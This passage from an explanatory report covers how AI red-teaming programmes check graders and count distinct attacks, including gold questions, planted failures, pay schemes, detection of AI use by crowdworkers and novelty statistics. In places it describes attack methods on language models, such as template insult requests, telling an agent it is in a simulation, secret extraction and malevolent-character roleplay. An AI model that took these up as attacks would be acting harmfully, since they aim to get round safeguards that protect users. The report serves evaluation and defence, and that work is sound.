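| 50 | 42 | 6% | 9% |
| 100 | 84 | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 42% | under 0.1% |

With 20 questions, lowering the pass mark rejects fewer good graders but passes more poor ones. Adding questions reduces both errors, but only if the pass mark lies between the two accuracy levels the programme wants to tell apart. A 90% pass mark on a 100-question test rejects 42% of graders whose true accuracy is 90%, which is more than the 20-question test did.

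If one task in ten is a gold question, a grader would have to judge 1,000 conversations to answer the hundred needed for a result.

A sequential probability ratio test, which continues until the result is clear, takes fewer questions. The programme tracks how many times more likely the grader's answers would be from someone who is right 90% of the time than from someone who is right 75% of the time. Each correct answer multiplies this ratio by 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, and each wrong one by 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4, so one mistake cancels about five correct answers. The grader passes when the ratio reaches 19 and fails when it drops to 1/19. These limits keep the chance of passing a 75% grader to about 5%, and likewise the chance of failing a 90% grader.

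A grader who makes no mistakes passes after 17 questions, and one who gets the first four wrong fails at that point. Graders at the two target levels need between 30 and 40 questions on average, whereas a fixed test with similar error rates needs about 70. Graders who are right about 83% of the time take the longest to classify, at around 60 questions on average, so the programme also needs a maximum number of questions and a rule for graders who reach it.

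### What easy gold questions miss

These calculations all assume that gold questions are as hard as the rest of the work. If staff keep only the conversations on which experts agree, they will mostly keep easy ones. In the study by Wan and colleagues, automated evaluators disagreed on only a few responses, but those included most of the successes. A gold set built from the responses they agreed on would leave out most of the successes that graders need to recognise.

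Suppose Maya is right on 98% of clear conversations and 60% of disputed ones. On a gold set of 20 clear conversations, she gets at least 18 right more than 99% of the time. Staff learn that she pays attention, but not that her verdicts on disputed conversations are barely better than guesses. Experts can settle some disputed cases by discussing them or by testing whether the instructions in a model's answer would work. Staff can then use the settled cases as hard gold questions, provided that a careful grader following the written rule would have reached the same answer.

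Surveys use an even easier kind of check, the attention question, which anyone who reads it can answer. In 2020, Pei, Mayer and colleagues warned in *Attention Please* that software could answer such questions automatically. Current language models answer them well, so a correct answer may no longer show even that a person read the question.

Gold questions catch people who answer at random. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed a contractor who had rated outputs for several AI companies and admitted to choosing at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no gold questions has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 right. Occasional sabotage is harder to spot. A grader who could be right 95% of the time but reverses one verdict in five will be right 77% of the time. They will reach 18 about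 13% of the time, and their results will look the same as those of an honest but less accurate grader.

### When workers pool what they see

Workers can defeat gold questions by identifying them. Checco and colleagues designed a browser plug-in to do this and tested it in simulations. Each worker's plug-in sends a fingerprint of every question to a shared server, which counts how often each one appears. The workers don't share any answers, because they only need to know which questions to answer carefully.

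Gold questions can be identified by how often they appear, because the programme reuses them. Checco and colleagues describe a typical job with 100 gold questions and 2,000 ordinary tasks, each ordinary task answered by three people. Under Figure Eight's default settings, each worker sees ten gold questions in the quiz and one more on every page. By the end of the job, each gold question will have appeared about 73 times if every worker does one page, or about 14 times if every worker does the maximum of nine, compared with three times for each ordinary task.

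Checco and colleagues ran the scheme on the records of a real job in which 336 people classified sentences from political texts. They assumed that everyone took part, answered suspected gold questions as they originally had, and guessed at gold questions the plug-in missed. Average accuracy on the gold questions never fell below the 70% pass mark. Once the server had enough data, the work took about a fifth of the original time, except where gold questions were plentiful and ten people answered every ordinary task. On a second, larger job, workers saved about half their time and lost four percentage points of accuracy. If only a tenth of the workers had taken part, they would have saved almost no time.

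Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In another experiment, Checco and colleagues gave people a plug-in that correctly marked every gold question in a set of product reviews. People spent more time on the marked questions but didn't neglect the rest. Their accuracy on unmarked questions was 89%, compared with 66% in a control group without the plug-in. Checco and colleagues suggest that people may work better when they are less anxious about hidden checks. But accuracy on ordinary questions had averaged about 90% in an earlier pilot, so the control group may have been unusually weak. The participants also knew the employer had supplied the plug-in, and presumably suspected someone was watching.

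Using more gold questions is an obvious defence, but Checco and colleagues estimate that raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the crowd's work. Showing the least-used gold question first made hardly any difference. Keeping workers for longer helps, because fewer people then have to take the initial quiz. A programme can also check whether a worker agrees with other workers much more often on gold questions than on ordinary ones.

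In red-teaming programmes with small groups of graders, the graders may know one another. Ganguli and colleagues gave their reviewers a shared chat channel and encouraged them to discuss interesting conversations, because safety professionals had advised them that mutual support reduces the strain of reading harmful material. Graders in such a group would easily notice a gold conversation that everyone had seen. One remedy, which seems better than forbidding graders to talk, is to show each gold conversation to only as many people as an ordinary one. If 15 graders each need 20 gold conversations and three people read each one, the programme has to prepare 100 gold conversations instead of 20.

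### Targets with known answers

Because attackers write their own attempts, a programme can't test them with questions that have known answers, but it can give them a target with a known weakness. Staff might put a secret in a model's instructions and protect it imperfectly, or train the model to break a rule in certain circumstances. If an attacker finds nothing, staff know the attacker missed something.

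A planted failure tests whether attackers can detect failures, but not whether they report them honestly. To test honesty, the programme needs a target known to lack a particular failure. No one can certify that a language model has no failures at all, but staff can ask people to extract a password from a model that was never given one. Any password an attacker reports must be invented, but the model may have invented it and the attacker may have reported it honestly. Ganguli and colleagues found a group of 916 attacks that sought personal information, and when they checked the replies, they found that the model had made up some of the addresses.

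A programme should use both kinds of target, because an attacker who never reports anything will score perfectly on sound targets. Suppose Nils finds six of ten planted failures and makes two false claims on ten sound targets, while Olga finds four and makes none. With so few targets, these results don't reliably show that Nils is better at finding failures or that Olga is more careful. The 95% interval for Nils's detection rate runs from about 26% to 88%. Paying people only for successful attacks on sound targets would also be wrong, since nobody could earn anything.

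The largest published collection of targets with known answers is probably Crucible, a free training site run by the security company Dreadnode. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, such as extracting information that a model was supposed to protect. The site confirmed each solution with a cryptographically signed token, so graders didn't have to decide whether an attack had worked.

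Mulla and colleagues could count what people missed because each challenge was designed to be solvable. People succeeded on 2% of attempts but eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. About 41% of users solved none. Many of the misses probably came from lack of effort, since half of users made 18 attempts or fewer in total.

People who used automation at some point during a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automation may well help, but the comparison also reflects persistence. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after a few messages would count as a manual failure.

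### Do planted failures resemble real ones?

Software engineers have long planted bugs in programs to estimate how many natural bugs their testers have missed. The method, known as error seeding, assumes that testers find the same share of both:

natural bugs in total ≈ natural bugs found × planted bugs ÷ planted bugs found

If a red team finds eight of ten planted failures and 24 natural ones, the estimated total is 24 × 10 ÷ 8 = 30 natural failures, six of them still unfound. With only ten planted failures, chance alone makes this estimate very uncertain. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 44% to 97%, which puts the total between 25 and 54 natural failures.

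A larger error arises if planted failures are easier to find than natural ones. If the team finds 80% of planted failures but only 40% of natural ones, the model has 60 natural failures and 36 remain undiscovered, six times as many as the formula gives. Adding more planted failures of the same kind won't correct this.

A difference is likely for three reasons. Staff have to think of a failure before they can plant it, so planted failures tend to be problems they already understand. Staff can also easily misjudge the difficulty. If they remove a model's safeguards for one topic, anyone who asks about that topic will find the failure, but nobody will find a failure that depends on a particular unlikely phrase. Finally, people on a site like Crucible know that a solution exists, so they have more reason to continue after an hour without success than they would with an ordinary model.

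Programmes can plant more realistic failures by reusing natural ones. If red teamers found a weakness in an older version of a model and the developer later fixed it, staff can bring back the old version and ask new people to attack it. These failures still overrepresent the kind that somebody was able to find, and experienced red teamers may already have heard about them.

The ranking of people may be correct even when the formula fails. If natural failures differ from planted ones only in being harder to find, the people who find the most planted failures may also find the most natural ones. A programme can check this by comparing each person's results on both kinds, but it would need many attempts per person.

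### Pay by the batch, the hour or the success

Checks counter whatever behavior the pay scheme encourages. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers for each set of five conversations and Upwork freelancers $20 an hour. The Mechanical Turk workers could finish at least two sets an hour, earning at least $15 to $19. Someone who filled in a template and finished six sets in an hour would have earned $45 to $57.

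Some workers used templates, asking for one insulting term after another. Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to the incentive on Mechanical Turk to finish as many tasks as possible. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't report how often the hourly freelancers used templates. The two groups also differed in size and in how closely the researchers worked with them, so the study can't show how much of the low-effort work was due to the pay scheme.

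The safety professionals whom Ganguli and colleagues consulted gave another reason to pay for time, warning that quotas add to the stress of reading harmful content. The researchers followed their recommendation in the later review task, which was open only to Upwork freelancers.

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but gives people little reason to persist when an attack gets difficult. Paying for successes solves that problem but rewards exaggeration and repetition. A programme could reasonably pay by the hour and add a bonus for confirmed findings. It could use targets with planted failures to check whether people are making an effort, and sound targets to check whether they report failures that don't exist.

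### How many workers use AI?

Contractors can also save time by having a language model write their attacks or grades. Direct evidence of this in red teaming is scarce, partly because companies increasingly outsource the work and disclose little about it, as Gillespie and colleagues observe. The best figures come from online surveys. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found many more AI-generated answers in studies conducted after 2022.

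The rate of suspected AI use varies widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) report running the same five-minute survey in July and August 2025 on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a marketplace geared towards academic research, with about 50 people in each group. They suspected AI use in 84% of responses from Mechanical Turk and 8% from Prolific. Around 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators with many accounts may explain part of the difference.

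Xu and Malkin identified these respondents by recording when people copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, and by asking them directly. They had no independent proof of who had used AI. Their method would also work for graders who have to explain their verdicts in writing, but less well for attackers, who have legitimate reasons to paste text, such as trying a variation on an earlier message.

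Many employers treat unusually fast work as a sign that a crowdworker used AI, but this sign may be misleading. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, and nearly two-thirds of the 44 took unusually fast work as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, the suspected AI users were, if anything, slower. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else.

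Human readers do better than that but still make mistakes. Two researchers in Xu and Malkin's study read the responses and rated how likely each was to have come from AI. They missed 11 of the 46 people whom the paste records and self-reports had identified, and suspected six of the other 153. If the records and self-reports are correct, the readers caught 76% of AI users and wrongly suspected 4% of everyone else. At these rates, about 37% of the people they suspected would be innocent on a platform where 8% of people use AI, compared with about 1% on a platform where 84% do.

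Preventing AI use is also difficult. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of responses were nonsense or single words such as "yes". On Prolific, there were no suspected cases among 50 people who were asked not to use AI, compared with four among 50 who were not asked. This difference is encouraging but could be due to chance.

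Gold questions are a poor way to detect AI use, because a good model will answer most of them correctly. But they may still catch some people who use AI. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey got an easy multiple-choice question right only 67% of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people had AI write the long answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

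### Should it count against them?

AI companies and their vendors often treat undisclosed AI use as grounds for dismissal. Cox reports that contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people, have lost their jobs for it. Mercor, which supplied some of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, because clients pay for the experts' own judgement.

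This argument is strongest for graders. A developer that wants a language model's verdict can get one directly for much less money. When graders secretly consult the same model, their opinions are also no longer independent.

The case against AI help is weaker for attackers, because real adversaries use AI and a working attack reveals the same weakness whoever wrote it. Gray Swan's rules, as archived in June 2025, required participants to write every submission by hand. By August, its weekly practice contest, *Proving Ground*, let them use AI tools to write attacks as long as they sent each message themselves. Allowing AI tools makes sense if the goal is to find failures, but to measure a person's skill, the organisers have to know who had help and how much.

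Researchers also disagree about whether crowdworkers should be allowed to use AI. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 120 respondents answered a question about acceptable use, and 12% of them said crowdworkers should never use AI. About half accepted it for limited purposes such as correcting grammar, and some mentioned help for people working in a second language. One third thought it appropriate in studies about AI use. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted to using AI to fill it in.

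A clear rule that permits some uses of AI and requires workers to disclose them would probably produce better information than a ban. But workers will disclose AI use only if they still get paid, and often they don't. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-generated answers, 39% had rejected submissions and 39% had blocked workers.

The procedures Cox describes make a mistaken accusation hard to contest. One internal document tells reviewers on OpenAI projects not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead. It also tells them not to give reasons for their suspicions, since workers could use them to avoid being caught. Withholding the reasons is sensible, but it leaves an innocent contractor with nothing specific to answer. Before dismissing anyone, a programme could ask them to grade a few conversations in a supervised session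 and explain their verdicts aloud.

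## How can a new attack be told from a repeat?

Ganguli and colleagues report that some of Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 reused a template with two blanks, one for the target of an insult and one for the first letter of the insulting word. With 20 targets and 26 letters, a worker could produce 520 attacks from one idea. If the model answers one of these requests, it will probably answer most of the others, so the developer learns very little from the later successes.

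Judging workers by success rate rewards them for reusing a template. Suppose a worker's template succeeds 60% of the time and an untried idea succeeds 10% of the time. Over 100 attempts, the template should produce 60 successes but only one finding, while 100 different ideas should produce ten successes and ten findings. A worker who wants a high success rate has a reason to stop exploring as soon as something works, and being paid per task adds a reason to hurry.

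Automated attackers have the same weakness. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tested how well several of them could find up to five different successful attacks for the same harmful request within 30 tries. The score averages the chances of finding at least one, two, three, four and five, so a method that always finds one attack but never a second scores 20%. Against one model, a method with an ordinary success rate of 89% scored 19%, while another with a rate of 94% scored 60%.

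### From identical texts to shared ideas

To count different attacks, a programme needs a rule for when two attacks are the same. The strictest rule is exact matching, in which software turns each text into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and discards any text whose fingerprint it has already seen. In the 2026 contest on hidden instructions to AI agents, Dziemian and colleagues did this for attacks on the same model in the same scenario. The check takes little computation and almost never discards anything original, but changing one letter changes the fingerprint, so it would keep all 520 template attacks.

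Measures of text similarity catch repeats with small changes. The simplest count shared words. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The two kinds can give different results for the same attacks. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had an automated attacker rewrite its prompts in the character of various invented people. One character raised the success rate from 11% to 28%. A diversity score based on shared words fell from 0.61 to 0.51, but two scores based on embeddings rose very slightly. This suggests that the more successful attacks were more repetitive in their vocabulary, but perhaps not in their ideas.

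Comparing attacks by their wording can also mislead when the measure works as intended. The same trick produces rather different texts when it is used for different requests, while attacks on the same request share much of their vocabulary even if the tricks differ. Strategy tags are meant to avoid this problem. A language model describes the idea behind each attack, and the programme compares the descriptions instead of the attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* extracted 105,438 tactics from real users' conversations in this way and grouped them into 5,688 clusters. It compared the tactics' definitions, not their names, because the model had sometimes given the same tactic very different names.

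An expert can recognise that two attacks with no words in common exploit the same weakness, or that changing one word has created a new attack. The expert can ask whether a single fix would stop both attacks, since a developer would then treat them as one problem. Sometimes staff can test this by putting in a fix for the first attack and rerunning the second. Experts can't read every successful attack in a large contest, but they can read a few from each group sorted by software and all those that fit no group.

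The programme also has to decide what to compare an attack with when judging whether it is new. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measured novelty against its own starting examples, public benchmarks and known families of attacks. By this standard, an attack adapted from a public forum isn't new. If it works, the developer still needs to know about it and may well want to pay for it, but it is weak evidence of the red teamer's originality.

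### Between 5 and 8,648 attacks

The 2026 contest shows how much the rule matters. Its organisers published several counts that could each pass for the number of different attacks.

| What is counted | Count |
|---|---|
| Successes left after removing identical texts | 8,648 |
| Groups of similar strategy descriptions | nearly 1,000 |
| Strategies on the final list | 27 |
| Families of near-identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios | 5 |

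The counts in the middle come from strategy tags. A language model gave each submission up to eight tags with descriptions, more than 150,000 in all. Dziemian and colleagues embedded the descriptions and grouped them with K-means, which requires the analyst to choose the number of groups beforehand, so the figure of nearly 1,000 is largely a choice and doesn't measure how many strategies there were. A model then summarised each group from ten random examples, a stronger model shortened the list, and the researchers checked it by hand and settled on 27 strategies.

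A list of 27 strategies is useful for describing attacks but too coarse for comparing people. Even the rarest strategy appears in 1,152 attempts, so leaving out any one participant would probably not have removed a strategy from the list. The strategies also have similar success rates, between 3.0% and 4.3% for 24 of the 27, perhaps because the average attempt combined about four strategies and so counted towards the rate of each.

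The five families come from a separate analysis of the attacks' text. The researchers embedded successful attacks, linked every pair with a similarity above 0.8 (identical texts score 1), and counted each connected group as a family if it covered at least three scenarios. Four of the families each came from a single person, and the fifth came from nine people.

Whether those four people were original depends on whether attacks are compared by their wording or by their underlying idea. The attacks in the largest family told the agent that it was in a simulation. Their wording came from one participant, but 9,263 attempts in the contest carried the tag for simulations, games and fiction. That participant may have contributed an unusually good version of a common idea. The analysis also sampled at most nine successes per model and scenario, so it could have missed similar attacks by other people.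 Dziemian and colleagues also warn that participants may have arrived at similar templates because they knew the same published techniques.

The contest's organisers reported results for only one similarity threshold, so this invented example shows the effect of changing it. Pavel has six successful attacks in a chain, with similarities between neighbours of 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.78. Attacks further apart in the chain are less alike. Quinn has four attacks in a looser chain, with similarities between neighbours of 0.81, 0.65 and 0.55. None of Pavel's attacks resembles any of Quinn's.

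| Link attacks with similarity above | Pavel's clusters | Quinn's clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 2 |

Pavel is a more original attacker than Quinn at a threshold of 0.98, but a less original one at 0.80. At 0.80, linking also puts Pavel's first and fifth attacks in the same cluster because each attack resembles the next, even though the first and fifth may have little in common. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in the contest, where the average similarity within each family was at least 0.83.

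No single similarity threshold is correct for every programme, because a score of 0.8 from one embedding model doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. A programme can have experts sort a few hundred pairs of attacks into "same idea" and "different idea", then choose the threshold that best reproduces their decisions. If a slight change in the threshold reverses the order of two red teamers, the programme shouldn't rank one above the other.

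The number of clusters also grows with the number of attacks. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) ran the same clustering procedure on the output of an automated attacker in two modes. The mode with more successes produced 24 clusters of requests and the other produced 14, but the extra clusters were mostly finer divisions, and both modes covered a similar range of harms. The procedure also required at least 15 attacks to form a cluster, so a person who used a good idea only once would get no credit for it.

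Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large sample and a small one. They use rarefaction, which means drawing random subsamples of equal size from both and counting the species in each. A programme could likewise draw 20 of each red teamer's successful attacks at random, count the clusters they fall into, and average the count over many draws.

### Counting without a threshold

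Another approach gives partial credit for partial novelty. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested AI models with attacks assembled from a list of 67 techniques. The list allows more than 100 million combinations, so counting distinct combinations would mean very little. They instead measured the overlap between two attacks by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either. If two attacks use four techniques each and share two, their overlap is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

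From these overlaps they calculated an effective number of distinct successes. When *n* successes count equally and every pair has the same overlap, the formula becomes

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × overlap)

Ten successes count as ten if they have no overlap and as one if they are identical. If every pair has an overlap of 0.33, ten successes count as 2.5 and a hundred count as 2.9. This removes the reward for repetition, but it also gives little credit to someone who keeps finding new additions to an old trick. The method was also designed for automated tests, in which the ingredients of every attack are known. For attacks written by people, someone would first have to tag the techniques, and mistakes in the tags would change the overlaps.

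The same tests suggest that expertise can greatly raise the success rate without adding much variety. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in at least one dangerous field, compared with 385 of 500 combinations guided by experts. But the experts' attacks worked best against the same models and in the same fields as the random ones. Timm and colleagues concluded that expertise had made attacks on known weak points more effective but had not revealed different ones. However, the experts were choosing from the same 67 techniques, so they had little opportunity to find other weak points.

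### What would be missing without this person?

Counting each person's clusters still gives several people full credit for the same discovery. To measure what one person added, a programme can calculate their marginal contribution, which is the number of different findings with everyone included minus the number without that person.

Suppose Rosa finds strategies A, B, C and D, Samir finds A, B and C, and Tara finds C and E. Together they have found five strategies. The programme would lose only D without Rosa, only E without Tara, and nothing without Samir.

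| | Rosa | Samir | Tara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies found | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Credit to the first finder, if the order is Rosa, Samir, Tara | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Credit to the first finder, if the order is Samir, Tara, Rosa | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average over all six orders | 2.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Samir's marginal contribution of zero is misleading. If the programme dropped both him and Rosa, it would lose strategies A, B and D, although the pair's marginal contributions add up to only one. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues describe the same problem in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, which compares programs that solve logic problems. Scoring each program on its own results rewards near-copies of a good one. But two identical programs each have a marginal contribution of zero, even if no other program can do what they do. The paper recommends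 the Shapley value, which is the average in the table's last row. In this example, it divides the credit for each strategy equally among the people who found it.

Low scorers can contribute a lot to a group. In *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016), the algorithm that performed worst on its own made the largest marginal contribution, because it did well where the others did badly. Similarly, Tara found the fewest strategies, but she found one that nobody else did.

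Averaging over all orders ignores who was first. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, argue that this is unfair to older algorithms that were innovative when they appeared but were later surpassed. They proposed averaging only over orders in which older algorithms come before newer ones. Among versions of a well-known sorting algorithm, this method gave the most credit to one from 1961, although the newest, from 2009, performed best.

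Whether the order of discovery should count depends on the decision being made. A developer learns nothing from a second report of the same weakness, so paying only the first finder is reasonable. But if Samir found A independently a day after Rosa, he showed the same ability and just started later, so someone deciding whom to hire should give him credit. To tell whether he could have copied the idea, the programme needs to record who could see whose attacks. It also needs many findings per person, because in a group this small one lucky discovery changes every row of the table.

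### How likely is the next success to be new?

A programme that has grouped its successes by strategy can also estimate what it hasn't found. *STADS* (2018) borrows the method from ecology and applies it to fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with generated inputs to see what goes wrong. Each new kind of behaviour counts as a new species. The main tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes:

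chance that the next success is new ≈ strategies seen exactly once ÷ successes so far

If a programme has 200 successes, and 30 strategies appear only once among them, the estimated chance that the next success will use a new strategy is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. This estimate comes from treating each success as if it had come last. Its strategy would then have been new only if no other success had used it, which is true of 30 of the 200.

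The estimate has a fairly wide margin of error. If another 15 strategies appear exactly twice, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 22%. The estimate also measures the chance of seeing a new strategy, not how many strategies are left to find. Ecologists often calculate a lower bound for that number by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 30² ÷ (2 × 15) = 30, so at least about 30 strategies probably remain. There could be many more if most of them are very rare.

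The chance of finding something new and serious can't exceed the chance of finding anything new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses this when a fuzzer has found no errors, because the estimated chance of finding anything new then limits how likely the next input is to expose an error. The paper also notes that one input can belong to several species. If each success carries several strategy tags, as in the 2026 contest, the formula gives the expected number of new strategies in the next success, which is not quite the same as the chance that it contains at least one.

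The estimated chance that the next successful attack will be new depends on how the programme groups its attacks. If it only removes identical texts, all 200 successes count as different and the estimate is 100%. If it uses a short list of broad strategies, none will appear only once and the estimate will be zero. The contest's 27 strategies would almost inevitably give an estimate of zero, because the researchers made the list by summarising the attacks they already had.

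A few prolific people can also distort the estimate. Suppose one person produced 60 of the 200 successes with a single template. If that person leaves, the remaining 140 successes still include 30 strategies seen once, and the estimated chance that the next success is new rises from 15% to 21%. The estimate assumes that the same attackers will continue in the same way. This is less likely for people than for a fuzzer, because red teamers get bored, read about new tricks, and look elsewhere once someone has claimed the reward for a finding.

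### Using the overlap between two people

Capture–recapture starts from the overlap between separate searches. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In software inspection, the method compares the defects that reviewers find when they read the same document independently. For two reviewers, the formula is

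total ≈ found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both

If Uma finds 20 failures, Viktor finds 15, and six are the same, Viktor has found 30% of Uma's. If he also found 30% of all failures, there are 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50 in total. The two have found 29 between them, which leaves about 21 undiscovered. Error seeding uses the same reasoning with planted bugs, but Uma's findings have the advantage of being natural failures.

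Published data allow a rough version of this calculation for attacks on chatbots. *WildTeaming at Scale* found 2,526 clusters of tactics in one public collection of conversations, 3,903 in another, and 5,688 when it combined them. That implies about 741 clusters in both and a total of roughly 13,300, more than half of them in neither collection. The paper doesn't make this estimate, and it should be treated cautiously because clusters can merge or split when a researcher combines two datasets, and a looser similarity threshold would give a much smaller total.

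Small overlaps between people are common in usability testing, where evaluators look for features of a product that confuse its users. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001), in *The Evaluator Effect*, reviewed 11 studies in which several people evaluated the same system with the same method. They measured agreement between two evaluators as the number of problems both found, divided by the number either found. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. By this measure, Uma and Viktor's agreement would be 6 ÷ 29, or 21%. Disagreement occurred among both novices and experienced evaluators, and over severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

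If red teamers differ in what they find, as usability evaluators do, then one capable person's failure to find a weakness is little evidence that none exists, and a programme will usually learn more by adding a second person than by giving the first one more time. Two people who find different weaknesses may also both be good. But some of the disagreement in usability studies may come from evaluators describing the same problem differently, and the same difficulty arises in telling new attacks from repeats.

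### Unequal skill and shared tricks

The two-person formula assumes that the second person is just as likely to find a failure the first person found as any other failure. The table shows the formula's average estimate in some invented cases, each with 100 real failures.

| Situation | Found by first | Found by second | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches, equal skill | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
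| First person five times as effective | 50 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| 20 easy failures (80% chance) and 80 hard ones (10%) | 24 | 24 | 13.6 | 42 |
| Both learned the same ten attacks from a forum | 20 | 20 | 11.1 | 36 |
| Each knows a different half of the failures better | 20 | 20 | 3 | 133 |

Unequal skill causes no error in the second row, because the better person is five times as likely to find each failure. A simpler method that assumes everyone is equally skilled would wrongly put the total at 180. In practice, the advantage probably varies from one failure to another. An expert in chemistry may find failures that most people have no chance of finding, and these never appear in the overlap between two laypeople's findings.

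Shared tricks make the estimate too low because they increase the overlap between people's findings. The two people in the fourth row have more than half of their findings in common, so the formula implies that few failures remain, although they have found only 29 of the 100. This will often happen with red teamers who trade attacks in the same chat server. Good–Turing has a similar bias. When many people use the same popular attacks, fewer strategies appear only once, so the method underestimates an outsider's chance of finding something new. Differences in specialism raise the capture–recapture estimate, so a programme can't assume that its figure is a minimum.

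Estimates based on the overlap between crowdworkers cannot reveal an attack that none of them thought to try, and Anthropic's 2022 data contain an example. Although the models' training data included some computer code, Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for harmful programs among the 38,961 attacks. They thought that more domain experts, or instructions that mentioned code, might have produced such requests. Anthropic's staff, who attacked the models informally, also found kinds of successful attack that were absent from the crowd's data, including one that asked the model to play a malevolent character.

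## Do qualification tests predict who finds real failures?

Anthropic's 2022 crowd of red teamers missed several kinds of attack that the company's own staff found. Other recruits might have found them, but organisers usually have to choose red teamers before seeing them work. One way to choose is to require people to pass a qualification test before they get paid or advanced work. Prospective attackers might enter a contest or try practice targets, and prospective graders might judge conversations that experts have already graded.

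Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts later performance on the job. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 0 means the score is no help and 1 means it forecasts perfectly. Nobody appears to have published this correlation for AI red teamers. Two exercises come fairly close, and research on hiring and on other crowdwork gives some idea of what to expect.

### What a proof would need

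The success rate of people who pass a qualification test can't show whether the test works unless we also know how the rejected people would have done. Suppose 100 people take a test, 30 pass, and 21 of those 30 (70%) go on to find a serious failure in a real product. If 49 of the 70 rejected people (also 70%) would have found one too, the test made no difference. If only seven of them (10%) would have, the test was excellent at selecting people who find failures.

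To tell these cases apart, a programme has to record everyone's test score, let in some people who scored badly, and compare what they all find on real targets. Programmes may be reluctant to pay people who failed the test, but they don't need many. They could reserve a third of the places for a lottery among those who failed. A cheaper option is to hold the lottery only among people within a few points of the pass mark. That would show whether the pass mark is sensible, but not how the lowest scorers would have done.

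Everyone also needs the same targets, hours and brief, and the graders shouldn't know who passed. The test brief should match the job brief. When Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions to an automated attacker, it succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. A similar effect in people wouldn't change who does best if it were equal for everyone, but a test with an open-ended brief may favour people with many ideas, while a job with a narrow brief may favour people who keep working on a single problem.

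### NIST's qualifier and its follow-up

In September and October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, ran an online contest for adults living in the United States. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for the organisers, describe it in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. The contest enrolled 457 people, who attacked three language models in the television, food and travel scenarios of NIST's pilot evaluation. According to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024), the participants' task was to find as many "violative outcomes" as possible.

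The organisers then chose red teamers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held in person at a security conference in Virginia that October. The red teamers tested four applications volunteered by their owners. They found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards in two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays reporting by WIRED. The government never published its report on the exercise.

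Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises like this one can supply capable red teamers from outside the AI companies, and the 139 findings made in two days support that claim. One person who qualified wrote a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, and was amazed that developers now have to worry about "a humanities Ph.D." breaking their models.

But the findings can't show that the qualifier picked the right people, because no low scorers took part. Thirty people chosen at random from the 457 might have found 40 ways past the safeguards, or 139. The Decoder reports around 40 participants, more than the 30 top scorers. If the extra ten were red teamers who hadn't qualified, their results would be a useful comparison, but they may have been organisers or company staff.

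Matching findings to individual scores would also be hard. The organisers divided the red teamers into two teams, and *Red Teaming 2*, a first-person account, describes working collaboratively. If one person suggests an idea, a second makes it work and a third writes it up, the record may show one finding for the team.

### How far the test resembled the job

The two exercises differed in ways that could weaken any link between them.

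| | Online qualifier | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several weeks, at home | Two days, in person |
| Targets | Three text models | Four applications, including a video generator |
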